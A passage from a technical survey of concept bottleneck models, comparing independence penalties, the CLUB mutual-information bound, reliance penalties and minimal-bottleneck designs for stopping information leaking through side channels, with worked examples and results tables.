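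Andersson and colleagues give the full version of the penalty, which subtracts the averages and includes every entry. They also raise the problem of scale. If a network multiplies its whole side channel by 0.01, the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. The next layer can multiply its weights by 100 and produce the same output as before, so the side channel still carries the same information. Andersson and colleagues say that their design prevents this because the side channel passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. That looks like a weak safeguard, since shrinking a ReLU's input shrinks its output by the same factor. Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations, which turns it into a correlation, would stop this rescaling from lowering the penalty.

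Their evidence that the penalty helps comes mainly from simulated cells, where the true effect of an edit is known. They separately varied the penalty, the decoder and the form of the concept layer on three simulated datasets. In models with one number per concept, replacing an older orthogonality loss with the cross-covariance penalty made edits more accurate. Feeding the concepts to every layer of the decoder helped only in models that also used that penalty and one number per concept.

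The full model also did far better on real immune cells than the earlier design it was based on. For one group of T cells, its error was 0.17, compared with 2.23 for the earlier model, on a scale where 1 is the error from using the most similar group of cells in the training data. But the two models differ in all three components, so we can infer little from this comparison about the effect of the penalty alone.

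### Orthogonality losses and the linear-kernel criterion

The earlier cell-editing design used a cosine loss, which pushes the concept vector and the side-channel vector of each example towards a right angle. Andersson and colleagues dropped it partly because it requires the two vectors to have the same number of entries. A more serious problem is that two vectors at a right angle can still hold the same information. If the concept vector is (c₁, c₂), a side channel holding (−c₂, c₁) contains a complete copy of the concepts, yet it is always at a right angle to the concept vector because −c₁c₂ + c₂c₁ = 0.

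Other methods work on the directions that represent concepts inside a network rather than the values for each example. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* scores a concept by the average cosine between its direction and those of all other concepts. But concepts with perpendicular directions can still have correlated values. If a network's first two units have a correlation of 0.8, a concept read from the first and a concept read from the second have perpendicular directions, but their values also have a correlation of 0.8. Perpendicular directions guarantee uncorrelated values only after whitening, which is why Chen and colleagues whiten before they rotate.

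The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion is large when pairs of photographs with more similar concept values also tend to have more similar side-channel values. It equals tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², where K and L are the matrices of concept and side-channel similarities between n photographs, and H is the matrix that subtracts averages.

With a linear kernel, similarity is a dot product, so K = CCᵀ and L = RRᵀ, where C and R hold the concept values and side-channel values of all the photographs. Substituting these gives ‖CᵀHR‖²/(n − 1)², which is the cross-covariance penalty that Andersson and colleagues use, so the linear-kernel version misses the same kinds of dependence. A Gaussian kernel, under which similarity falls off with distance, gives a better penalty. Given enough data, that penalty is zero only when the side channel is independent of the concepts, though in practice its sensitivity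 depends on the chosen kernel width.

### Leaks that have zero covariance

Covariance penalties miss some leaks completely. In the earlier wing-colour example, one unit was 0 for one colour and randomly +1 or −1 for the other. It had zero covariance with the colour, but the colour could always be determined from its value.

The plus and minus signs need not be random. Suppose there are three species, one brown, one red with a hooked beak and one red with a straight beak, and the two red species are equally common. Let r be 0 for the brown species, +1 for the hooked red one and −1 for the straight red one. The covariance with wing colour is still zero, but r alone identifies the species. Even a linear layer can decode it by giving the three species the scores 1, 2r and −2r and choosing the highest. A network trained to be accurate while keeping covariance low could easily learn such a code.

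A penalty applied to each concept separately can also miss information about combinations of concepts. Suppose c₁ means "red wing" and c₂ means "hooked beak", the two are independent and evenly split, and the side channel r is 1 when exactly one of them is true (r = c₁ XOR c₂). Half of all red-winged birds have r = 1, and so do half of all brown-winged ones, so r shares no information with c₁ or, by the same argument, with c₂. But r shares a full bit with the pair, so anyone who knows r and c₂ can work out c₁.

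A label predictor could then ignore the wing concept and compute the wing colour from r and the beak concept. A birdwatcher who corrected the wing concept would see no change in the predicted label. Covariance does not detect this leak, and neither does a penalty that sums the side channel's mutual information with each concept separately. The penalty has to measure the side channel's dependence on all the concepts jointly.

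### CLUB, an upper bound on mutual information

Mutual information captures every form of dependence, but computing it requires probability distributions that are unknown. The standard tool in this field is the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB), introduced by Cheng, Hao et al. (2020). Oguntola et al. and Zabounidis et al. both use it.

Its derivation starts from one way of writing mutual information, with c now standing for the whole list of concepts and r for the whole side channel:

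I(C;R) = E[log p(r|c)] − E[log p(r)].

The first term is the average log-probability of a photograph's side channel given its own concepts. The second is the same average without knowledge of the concepts. The obstacle is p(r), the overall distribution of the side channel, which is the average of p(r|c) over all concept lists. Cheng and colleagues replace the logarithm of that average with the average of the logarithm:

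CLUB = E[log p(r|c)] for matched pairs − E[log p(r|c)] for mismatched pairs.

In a mismatched pair, the side channel comes from one photograph and the concepts from another. The logarithm curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. CLUB therefore never subtracts too much, so it is never below the true mutual information. CLUB equals the mutual information only when the side channel and the concepts are independent, and both quantities are then zero.

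The conditional distribution p(r|c) is usually unknown as well, so a small separate network q(r|c) learns to approximate it. For a given list of concepts, this network typically outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for the side channel. Training alternates between the small network and the main one:

1. Draw a batch of N photographs and compute the concepts cᵢ and side channel rᵢ of each.
2. Hold the main network fixed. Update q to increase the average of log q(rᵢ|cᵢ), so that it gets better at predicting the side channel from the concepts.
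3. For each photograph i, pick another photograph k at random and compute Uᵢ = log q(rᵢ|cᵢ) − log q(r_k|cᵢ).
4. Hold q fixed. Update the main network to reduce its usual losses plus γ times the average of the Uᵢ, where γ is the weight of the penalty.
5. Return to step 1, because the update has changed the side channel and q is now out of date.

Picking one mismatched partner per photograph keeps the number of comparisons proportional to N. Using every possible partner would take N² and give the same answer on average.

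### A worked Gaussian case

Let the concept and the side channel be single numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The true mutual information is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits.

Given c, the side channel r is Gaussian with mean 0.8c and variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so its log-probability is a constant minus (r − 0.8c)²/0.72. The squared distance averages 0.36 for matched pairs, which contributes −0.50, and 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 for mismatched pairs, which contributes −2.28. CLUB is the difference, 1.78 nats, about three and a half times the true mutual information.

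For a general correlation ρ, the same calculation gives ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | True mutual information (nats) | CLUB with the exact conditional (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 9.26 |

CLUB's estimate of mutual information is about twice the true value when dependence is weak and many times the true value when it is strong. This makes CLUB a poor measurement, but it may be an advantage in a penalty, because the pressure is greatest on side channels that nearly copy the concepts.

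However, the estimate depends on how well q models r given c. If q is too simple or has had too little training, it may predict the same distribution for r whatever c is. The matched and mismatched terms are then equal and the estimate is 0, although the true value is still 0.51.

An outdated q can give an even worse estimate. Suppose q has learned the relationship perfectly, and the main network then reverses the sign of its side channel. The side channel contains as much information as before, but the estimate drops from 1.78 to −1.78. So if the main network changes faster than q can adapt, the penalty will be low even though the network hasn't removed any information. Step 2 of the loop is meant to prevent this, and running it several times for each update of the main network gives more protection for little extra compute.

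### When CLUB stays an upper bound

Cheng and colleagues prove a condition under which CLUB remains an upper bound with a learned q. Rearranging their terms gives an exact formula:

estimate = I(C;R) + D(mismatched ‖ q) − D(matched ‖ q).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q describes a set of pairs and is 0 when the description is perfect. The estimate is an upper bound as long as q describes the matched pairs at least as well as the mismatched ones. In the Gaussian case, when q is the exact conditional, D is 0 for the matched pairs and 1.27 for the mismatched ones, so the estimate is 0.51 + 1.27 = 1.78. When q doesn't depend on c, the best q has D = 0 for the mismatched pairs and D = 0.51 for the matched ones, so the estimate is 0.

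If the condition fails, the estimate can fall short of the true value by at most D(matched ‖ q), which can't be computed without knowing the true conditional distribution. Even when q's predictions have stopped improving, a developer may not know whether a more flexible q would predict better.

A leak can go undetected because of the form chosen for q. In their simulations, Cheng and colleagues used a Gaussian in which the side-channel units vary independently once c is known. Suppose two units are each +1 or −1 half the time, and are equal for red wings and opposite for brown ones. Each unit has mean 0 and variance 1 for either wing colour, so this q makes the same prediction for both colours and the estimate is 0, even though multiplying the two units recovers the wing colour every time. This q can detect the ±1 code from the three-species example, because there the variance of r depends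 on the wing colour, and q can capture that dependence.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a more general limit. It applies to any method that uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information that holds with 99% confidence for every possible distribution. Such a method will almost never report a bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats, so the number of samples needed to guarantee a large value grows exponentially with that value.

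This theorem applies only to guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information, and CLUB aims to be an upper bound. The theorem is also unlikely to matter for small concept sets. The side channel cannot share more information with the concepts than the concepts contain, which for CIFAR-100's superclasses is 3.0 nats (4.32 bits). With only 50 samples, the theorem's ceiling is 12.8 nats. The ceiling would matter a great deal for 112 unrelated yes/no concepts, which could contain up to 78 nats.

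The more relevant difficulty for this field is showing that the shared information is small. A low CLUB value shows this only if q is a good approximation. McAllester and Stratos propose instead an estimator that subtracts one estimated entropy from another. It works better for large values in their experiments, but it is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

Cheng and colleagues tested CLUB on simulated 20-dimensional data with true mutual information from 2 to 10 nats. It had the lowest bias of the estimators they compared and usually overestimated the true value, while the lower-bound estimators mostly underestimated it. The test was fairly easy because the data were Gaussian, or a smooth transformation of Gaussian data, and q was Gaussian too. Mutual information is harder to estimate when a side channel is under pressure to hide information.

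### Training an adversary to find the concepts

Adversarial removal trains an adversary to predict the concepts from the side channel, and trains the main network to make the adversary fail. CLUB's small network does the reverse and predicts the side channel from the concepts.

The two approaches bound mutual information from opposite sides. Wing colour has 1 bit of entropy when red and brown are equally common. If an adversary can predict it from the side channel with an average log loss of 0.3 bits, the side channel must contain at least 0.7 bits about it, and a better adversary might reveal more. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound, which Cheng and colleagues trace to Barber and Agakov, and a weak adversary will make the leakage seem to be gone too early. Minimising an upper bound is better in principle, because the mutual information must be zero if the bound is zero.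 But a learned q can lose that guarantee, so the practical difference is smaller than the theory suggests.

An adversary's task is easier in one respect, because it only outputs probabilities for some yes/no concepts, while q has to model the distribution of a whole vector of continuous numbers. An adversary with a hidden layer could multiply the two ±1 units and find the wing colour that the simple Gaussian q missed. But an adversary with a separate output for each concept would learn nothing from a unit that encodes c₁ XOR c₂, while a q that receives both concepts could predict that unit exactly.

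Both methods have to track a main network that keeps changing during training. If the main network reverses its code for red and brown, the adversary becomes confidently wrong and its loss rises above 1 bit, even though no information has been removed. The adversary must learn the new code before its loss is a useful measure of leakage again.

Cheng and colleagues compared CLUB with an adversarial method, domain-adversarial training, on a related problem. A classifier trained on one collection of pictures had to label pictures from another, so the aim was to separate what a picture showed from which collection it came from. When the classifier moved from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, the adversarial method reached 81.5% accuracy and CLUB reached 94.6%. The adversarial result came from a different overall design, so the gap cannot be attributed to the penalty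 alone.

A comparison within one design is more informative. In that comparison, a lower-bound estimator called MINE reached 88.4% on the same task, while two upper bounds other than CLUB reached about 76%. On a harder task, one of those two was so unstable that the training loss did not fall. Being an upper bound is therefore not enough to make a good penalty, and CLUB's numerical stability may explain as much of its success as its theory does. None of these tests involved named concepts.

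### CLUB in multi-agent games

Oguntola and colleagues gave an early demonstration of applying CLUB between concepts and a side channel. In their game, two "good" agents and one adversary move around a flat world with two landmarks. One landmark is the target, but the agents are not told which. The good agents earn reward for getting close to the target and keeping the adversary away from it, so they have a reason to mislead the adversary.

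Each agent's network has a belief layer with two sets of concepts: which landmark is the target, and how much each agent's distance counts towards the shared reward. A side channel carries whatever else the agent needs. The training loss has terms for the game reward, the accuracy of the beliefs and the CLUB penalty. The reward does not influence the belief predictor, so an agent cannot improve its score by reporting convenient beliefs.

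The study's main idea was instead to reward agents for correctly predicting each other's beliefs. The good agents' average reward was 1.89 without beliefs, 2.21 with beliefs and a side channel, and 2.76 when they were also rewarded for predicting other agents' beliefs. The results came from five training runs in one simple game, and the researchers called them preliminary.

Every version with beliefs had the CLUB penalty, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the agents would have ignored their beliefs without it. Oguntola and colleagues also did not test the effect of changing a belief by hand, and they left the comparison with whitening to future work. Zabounidis and colleagues, including Oguntola, made that comparison in a benchmark later that year, and CLUB did best at making networks depend on their concepts.

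### Predicted concepts and true concepts

A penalty can make the side channel independent of the true concepts or of the network's predicted ones. Neither is enough to prevent leakage when the predictions contain errors.

Suppose the concept predictor gets wing colour right for 80% of birds, with errors equally common in both directions. Let the side channel output a single bit, e, which is 1 when the prediction is wrong. (It can do so if its own layers predict wing colour more accurately than the concept predictor does.) Errors are equally common among birds predicted red and birds predicted brown, and among birds that are red and birds that are brown, so e is independent of the predicted colour and of the true colour, taken separately. A mutual-information penalty on either one would be zero, even if computed exactly.

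The label predictor can now recover the true colour by flipping the predicted one whenever e is 1. This makes the network accurate, but it also makes corrections backfire when the predicted colour is wrong. When the network mistakes a red wing for brown, e is 1 and the label predictor flips "brown" to "red". If a birdwatcher then corrects the concept to "red", e stays at 1, so the label predictor flips it back to "brown".

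The training method of Zabounidis and colleagues removes the incentive for this code, because a label predictor trained on the true concepts has no errors to flip. Andersson and colleagues apply their penalty to the predicted concepts and also pass these to the decoder, so the code remains possible. An independence penalty therefore also needs a label predictor trained on correct concepts, because independence limits what the side channel contains but not how the label predictor combines it with the concepts.

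## Penalising reliance on the side channel instead of its content

Debot and Marra measure and penalise how much a network's answers depend on the side channel. They think an independence penalty controls the wrong thing, namely what the side channel contains. In their view, a side channel full of concept information is harmless if the network would have given the same answer without it, but an answer that depends on the side channel is opaque even when the channel contains no concept information.

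They distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A network is functionally interpretable if a person can follow how it combines concepts and side channel into a label, as with a linear layer, logic rules or a small decision tree. A prediction is representation-interpretable if it comes only from quantities people understand, here the named concepts. A linear layer that reads one unlabelled unit is functionally interpretable, but its predictions are not representation-interpretable. The reverse is true of a deep network that reads only named concepts.

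### Running a model with and without its side channel

Debot and Marra write every side-channel model in one form:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c,z).

Here z is the side channel (r in the earlier formulas), and the sum runs over all possible concept lists c and side-channel values z. Most networks output one definite c and z, so only one term of the sum remains and the formula describes an ordinary forward pass. z can also be a choice of rule instead of a vector. In the concept memory reasoner, the network learns a list of logic rules, and z specifies which rule the label predictor applies to the concepts.

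The formula above describes the default mode. Bottleneck mode replaces p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every photograph, so the photograph can affect the label only through the concepts. Developers can compute p(z) by averaging the side channel over the training set or learn it during training.

The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two modes predict the same label. Despite its name, it does not measure statistical independence. In the CIFAR-100 example, a side channel that holds only a class's number within its superclass is independent of the concepts, yet the score is 20%. This is because the default mode is always right, while bottleneck mode receives only the superclass and picks at random among its five classes.

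A score from a finite test set has a margin of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a score measured on n independent examples is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.043 for n = 1,000. A measured score of 60% therefore has a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62%, but guaranteeing an interval that narrow with this inequality takes about 4,600 examples.

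The score also needs a baseline. If a yes/no label depends only on the side channel, bottleneck mode gives the same answer for every photograph. The score is then 50% if default mode answers "yes" half the time, and it can be 80% if it answers "yes" 80% of the time. So a score of 60% may mean very little reliance on the concepts.

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that corrections work. The earlier network's output was 0.1c + 0.3z, where z is three times c. With equal numbers of red and brown birds, z averages 1.5, so in bottleneck mode the network outputs 0.55 for red and 0.45 for brown. Both are on the correct side of the 0.5 cut-off, so the score is 100%. Yet correcting "red" to "brown" still leaves the prediction at "red".

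### The penalty on disagreement

The penalty is stricter than the score because it compares probabilities, not final labels. Training minimises

−log p(y|c,x) − α log p(c|x) + β · D(default mode, bottleneck mode),

where D is a distance between the two predicted distributions, and α and β are weights. In the red-and-brown network, the default probability of "red" differs from the bottleneck probability by 0.45 for every bird. Training can remove this difference without losing accuracy by moving all the weight to the concept.

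When concepts are incomplete, removing the difference makes the network less accurate. In the four-species example, only wing colour has a label, and the side channel supplies the beak shape. Suppose the network gives probability q to the right species and 1 − q to the other species with the same wing colour. Bottleneck mode gives each of them ½. If D is the total variation distance, one of the options that Debot and Marra suggest, then D is q − ½, and the task loss plus the penalty is −ln q + β(q − ½) per bird.

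For β up to 1, this is lowest at q = 1, so the penalty changes nothing. For β between 1 and 2, it is lowest at q = 1/β, so the network becomes less confident but still ranks the right species first. From β = 2 upwards, q is ½ and the side channel has no influence. At β = 2, accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 50% in one step, and the score rises from 50% to 100%. Real photographs differ in how much the side channel adds, which should make the trade-off more gradual.

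### Why independence is neither sufficient nor necessary

Debot and Marra argue that independence isn't sufficient because a side channel can carry information unrelated to the concepts, such as a class's number within its superclass. A person who reads "fish, 4" learns nothing about why the network predicted a shark rather than a trout.

The side channel doesn't have to be independent of the concepts either. A label predictor that gives it zero weight depends only on the concepts, whatever the side channel contains. A more interesting case is rule selection in the concept memory reasoner. Suppose the task is to decide whether two handwritten digits add up to 9, and the concepts are the digits. Ten pairs add up to 9, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. Each rule lists concepts that must be true or false, so covering the pairs takes ten rules, such as "the first digit is 4 and the second is 5".

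In default mode, the side channel selects the rule that fits the picture. In bottleneck mode, the label predictor applies all ten rules and answers "yes" if any holds. The two modes always agree, so the score is 100%, even though the side channel contains information about the digits. If a penalty made the side channel independent of the digits, the side channel could not indicate which rule fits, and the default mode would recognise only one in ten of the pairs that add up to 9.

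This is a strong objection to independence in designs where the side channel determines how to combine the concepts, including linear predictors that need it to compute XOR. The objection is weaker when the label predictor is flexible and the side channel is an ordinary vector. If the concepts are sufficient and the concept predictor is accurate, that label predictor can work without the side channel, so independence does not reduce accuracy.

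Agreement between the modes also doesn't explain the choice of rule. Debot and Marra make a similar point about the deep concept reasoner, in which the side channel generates a new rule for each input. Suppose the rule requires five concepts, all of which are true. A rule that required only one of them, or that always answered "yes", would give the same label, and nobody can tell why the network generated the longer one. A high score shows that the side channel made no difference to the label, but the default computation can still be opaque.

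### What independence offers in return

Someone who prefers independence can reply that it lets a reader trust the weight on each concept. With a linear label predictor ŷ = w₁c + w₂z, the average outputs for red-winged and brown-winged birds differ by

w₁ + w₂(E[z|red] − E[z|brown]).

If z is independent of wing colour, the bracketed term is zero and w₁ equals the full difference. In the network with weights 0.1 and 0.3, the difference is 1, so a reader who looked only at the concept's weight would underestimate the role of wing colour tenfold and could not detect the error from the score of 100%.

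Independence also makes bottleneck mode more meaningful. Bottleneck mode averages the network's predictions over p(z), while birds with concept list c have side channels distributed as p(z|c). If z and c are independent, the two distributions are the same, so bottleneck mode gives exactly the network's average prediction for birds with those concepts. Without independence, it may combine a red-wing concept with side-channel values that occur only for brown wings.

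Zabounidis and colleagues make a related argument about giving a network the concepts of another, randomly chosen picture. If the side channel is independent, they expect accuracy to fall by as much as the concepts contribute. They add that some side channels, such as the number within a superclass, make sense only alongside the right concept. With these, accuracy may fall almost to random guessing, even though the side channel supplies useful information.

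The other reply is that a reliance penalty can reduce accuracy. It treats the beak shape that the concepts lack in the same way as a leaked copy of the wing colour, and at full strength it removes both. Results from Marcou and colleagues on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, suggest how much accuracy could be lost. After they cut its 85 concepts to 9, a bottleneck that passed on only yes/no concepts reached 68% accuracy. Their model with a side channel reached 92%, close to the 92.5% of an ordinary network. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76%, so better concept predictions would not have closed the gap.

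A language-model experiment in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) had the same problem. The model's internal state was a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Removing the remainder raised the concepts' measured contribution to 100% by construction. It also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, from about 0.36 to 0.31, and the developers kept the remainder.

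Another option is to use opaque information only for some inputs, and to show when this happens. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) does this on CUB with a decision tree over the 112 concepts. For each bird, the tree either reaches a species from the concepts alone or passes the image to an ordinary classifier. A user then knows which answers the concepts fully explain. A developer could do something similar with a side-channel model by marking the inputs on which its two modes disagree.

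### Results on faces and digits

Debot and Marra tested their penalty on CelebA and MNIST-Addition. On CelebA, the labels were "male", "young" and "attractive", and the concepts were the remaining attributes, which are not enough to predict the labels. On MNIST-Addition, the digits fully determine the sum. They tested five designs, two with neural-network label predictors, one with a linear layer and two with logic rules, and tried penalty weights from 0 to 5.

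Like the models described earlier, the MNIST-Addition models with neural-network label predictors relied heavily on the side channel. The same designs reached high accuracy without this reliance when trained with the penalty, so the reliance came from how they were trained and the task did not require it.

The low scores without the penalty may slightly exaggerate this reliance. For models with vector side channels, the researchers used the average training vector in bottleneck mode because averaging predictions over every training example was too slow. The label predictor may never have received a similar vector during training, so some disagreements could come from the unfamiliar input. Penalised models did not have this problem because they learned their own p(z) and trained with it.

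In the linear CelebA models compared earlier, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points, a small enough loss to justify moving weight from unlabelled units to named concepts. But weights are an imperfect measure of reliance, because a side-channel unit with values ten times as large has the same effect with a tenth of the weight. The score is better evidence here because this rescaling doesn't change it.

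The penalty also made models respond more to corrected concepts. On MNIST-Addition, however, the linear predictors and the original concept memory reasoner still failed with the penalty, although the reasoner's rules could express addition. The reasoner succeeded only after the researchers gave it rules from decision trees trained on the true digits and labels, so the penalty also needs a label predictor that can learn the task from concepts.

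### Dropout and detached training

Debot and Marra compared their penalty on CelebA with side-channel dropout, which sets the whole side channel to zero at random during training. Dropout raised the score only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. This is because dropout rewards good predictions both with and without the side channel, but not agreement between them. In the four-species example, a flexible label predictor can therefore be right 100% of the time with the side channel and 50% without it, at any dropout rate below 1, and the score stays at 50%.

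That is a weakness only for someone who wants to give up accuracy for a higher score. A developer who wants to keep the beak shape but stop the network from ignoring the wing colour may prefer dropout. The comparison may also have been unfair to dropout. A dropout model learns that zero means "no side channel", so its score would be lower if bottleneck mode used the average vector instead, as the researchers describe for models without the penalty.

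Detached training lets the concepts explain as much as they can before the side channel adds anything. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, used it with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. They scored each picture against a list of named concepts and a set of learned, unnamed vectors. Their prediction is a sum, f(c) + g(z), and each training batch has two passes:

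1. Train f to predict the label from the named concepts alone.
2. Freeze f, then train g and the unnamed vectors to improve the sum.

Shang and colleagues treat the unnamed vectors as temporary. They replace each one in turn with a vector that training pulls towards a large bank of candidate concepts, until every part of the side channel has a name. Debot and Marra tested only an adaptation of the two-part training, with a neural network as f, and found that it raised the score slightly.

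Detached training works well when the concepts are accurate and sufficient, because g then has nothing to add. It fails when the side channel has better evidence about the same thing. In the earlier example, the predicted wing colour is right for 80% of birds and the side channel for 90%, with independent errors. In the first pass, f learns to shift the log-odds of "red" up or down by ln 4 = 1.39, and in the second, g learns to shift them by ln 9 = 2.20.

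The side channel therefore determines the prediction whenever the two paths disagree, and the two modes agree on only 74% of birds. If both paths wrongly indicate "red" and a birdwatcher corrects the concept to "brown", the sum is −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81, so the prediction stays "red". Detached training gives the concept its full weight but doesn't stop the side channel from overriding it. A strong enough reliance penalty would, but it would also reduce accuracy.

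### The completeness score

Havasi and colleagues had already used a model with two ways of making predictions. They train a small network q(z|c) to predict the side channel from the concepts, then compare how well the label predictor does with side channels drawn from q(z|c) and with those computed from the input. They use this comparison to estimate a completeness score, the share of the available task information that the concepts hold. They suggest that the score also helps to show how much a model relies on its side channel.

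Debot and Marra reply that the score can be 1 for a model that uses only its side channel. If z is a copy of the wing colour, q(z|c) can reconstruct z perfectly from the concept, so predictions don't get worse when z comes from q. Their bottleneck mode uses p(z) instead, which cannot reconstruct z. It also avoids putting a neural network between the concepts and the label, which would make an otherwise readable linear predictor hard to interpret.

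Probes that try to reconstruct a model's predictions from its concept scores, which Saralajew and colleagues used on CUB, have a similar limitation. A failed reconstruction is good evidence that information bypasses the scores, but a successful one is weaker evidence that none does, because a probe could also reproduce the predictions of a network that used only a copy of the concepts and not the scores themselves.

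The bird examples show how the two scores compare with the effect of a correction.

| What the label predictor uses | Sidechannel Independence Score | Completeness score | Does a correction change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing-colour concept only | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Concept for 10%, side-channel copy for 90% | 100% | 1 | No |
| Side-channel copy only | 50% | 1 | No |
| Concept and an independent beak shape, four species | 50% | ½ | Yes |

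Neither score shows whether corrections work, so developers have to test corrections directly. Havasi and colleagues did this with hospital records, using concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a score that warns of a patient's deterioration. They withheld some groups of concepts and gave the model 20 unlabelled yes/no units instead. Corrections worked as well as in a model trained with all the concepts. On CUB, with 100 unlabelled units, corrections were less effective only when training included just one or two groups of concepts.

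These models had neither an independence penalty nor a reliance penalty. But their label predictors learned from the true concepts, so they had no reason to treat a concept as unreliable, which probably helps explain why corrections kept working.

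## Limiting what each concept value can carry

A network that learns to predict wing colour from one of its values must put the wing colour into that value, but the concept loss does not keep other information out. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that these models therefore have no real bottleneck. In the extreme case, one concept value could encode the whole photograph and still predict its concept perfectly.

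Penalties on the side channel don't limit the extra information that concept values carry, and a reliance penalty can increase it. Suppose a strong penalty stops a network's predictions from depending on a side channel that holds the beak shape. With joint training and soft values, information about the beak shape can move into the wing value, as in the earlier example where red-winged birds scored 0.97 with a hooked beak and 0.91 with a straight one. The network uses that value in both default mode and bottleneck mode, so its predictions match for every bird and the penalty is zero. Debot and Marra avoid this with the rounding and stopped gradient described earlier.

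### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, is a rule for choosing a representation Z of an input X. It minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;T),

where T is some target and β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. A representation is sufficient if it holds everything that X reveals about the target, and minimal if it holds nothing more.

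If the target in the four-species example is wing colour, a constant representation scores 0, one that holds only the wing colour scores 1 − β, and one that holds the whole species scores 2 − β. For any β above 1, the representation that holds only the wing colour has the lowest score, which is the best. If the target is the species instead, a representation that holds the whole species scores 2 − 2β, and for β above 1 the best representation includes the beak.

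The target determines whether beak information in the wing value counts as a leak. Almudévar and colleagues use each value's own concept as its target. The other recent design in this section also rewards information about the task label, which is an important difference.

### Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models

Almudévar and colleagues train each concept value ĉⱼ to be a minimal sufficient statistic of its concept cⱼ. The usual concept loss makes the value sufficient. To make it minimal, they penalise I(ĉⱼ;X|cⱼ), the information the value holds about the photograph once the true concept is known. For the doctored wing value, this is 1 bit.

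Since they can't compute that quantity directly, they minimise an upper bound. A "representation head" q predicts the value from the true concept alone, and the bound measures how far the value's actual distribution is from that prediction:

I(ĉⱼ;X|cⱼ) ≤ E[D(p(ĉⱼ|x) ‖ q(ĉⱼ|cⱼ))].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q predicts the distribution perfectly for every photograph, the value reveals nothing beyond the concept.

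In practice the formula becomes very simple. The network adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, and q is a Gaussian of the same width, centred on a target tⱼ that is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence is then half the squared distance between the value's mean and its target, so the full training loss is

task loss + β · concept loss + γ Σⱼ (ĉⱼ − tⱼ)².

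Suppose the value for red-winged birds averages 3.5 with a hooked beak and 2.5 with a straight one. Each mean is 0.5 from the target, so the bound is 0.125 nats, and the true leak is about 0.11. Scaling the beak signal down doesn't preserve it, as it would under a cross-covariance penalty, because the noise drowns a smaller signal. (A note in the appendix describes a small learned network in place of the fixed targets, so it is unclear which version produced the results.)

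This also changes how corrections work. Koh and colleagues use percentiles to correct raw scores. Almudévar and colleagues object that these percentiles ignore how the scores are distributed among birds that really have red wings. In their model, a correction sets the value to the target for "red", which is close to what the label predictor received for red-winged birds during training. A concept with several options can also have one target per option, so developers don't need to split wing colour into separate yes/no questions.

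To test for leaks, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some properties from training and checked whether the concept values still revealed them. On CUB, for example, they withheld 15 of the 27 groups of concepts. They trained one classifier to predict each withheld property from the true concepts, and another that also received the network's concept values. They measured the leak as the second classifier's improvement over the first, as a share of the property's entropy. In two of the five datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task is to name the shape of an object in an artificial scene, and the researchers withheld the object's horizontal position or the colours of the floor and wall.

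Each cell of the table gives the average leak and then the task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary soft bottleneck | Minimal model, low γ | Minimal model, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
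| AwA2 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On the artificial scenes, a strong penalty removed the leak completely, and task accuracy fell to roughly the level possible from the concepts alone. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider this drop a drawback, because the ordinary model's near-perfect score came from information beyond its named concepts. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling by at most half a percentage point on any dataset.

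The low-γ result on Shapes3D shows a weakness in the leak measure. The concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, yet this model reached 100%, so its concept values must still have carried the object's shape. The measure tests each withheld property separately, so it can miss information about combinations of them, much as a penalty on single concepts misses an XOR code.

On the photographs, the leak fell by about as much as it varies between runs, probably because the concepts there are uncertain. If a photograph leaves a 70% chance that the wing is red, the value that minimizes the squared error is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, not 3. The value then reveals the network's confidence, which depends on much else in the picture. On CIFAR-10, where the leak barely changed, the networks got only 85% of concept labels right, compared with 100% on the artificial scenes. Almudévar and colleagues report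 that removing the leak completely is hard on more varied data.

The penalty helped more with corrections. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, ordinary bottlenecks sometimes made more mistakes after someone corrected several concepts, while the minimal models improved. These models did best at low and medium γ, where they still leaked a little. On AwA2, where every design leaked little, corrections worked about equally well in all of them.

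### Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models

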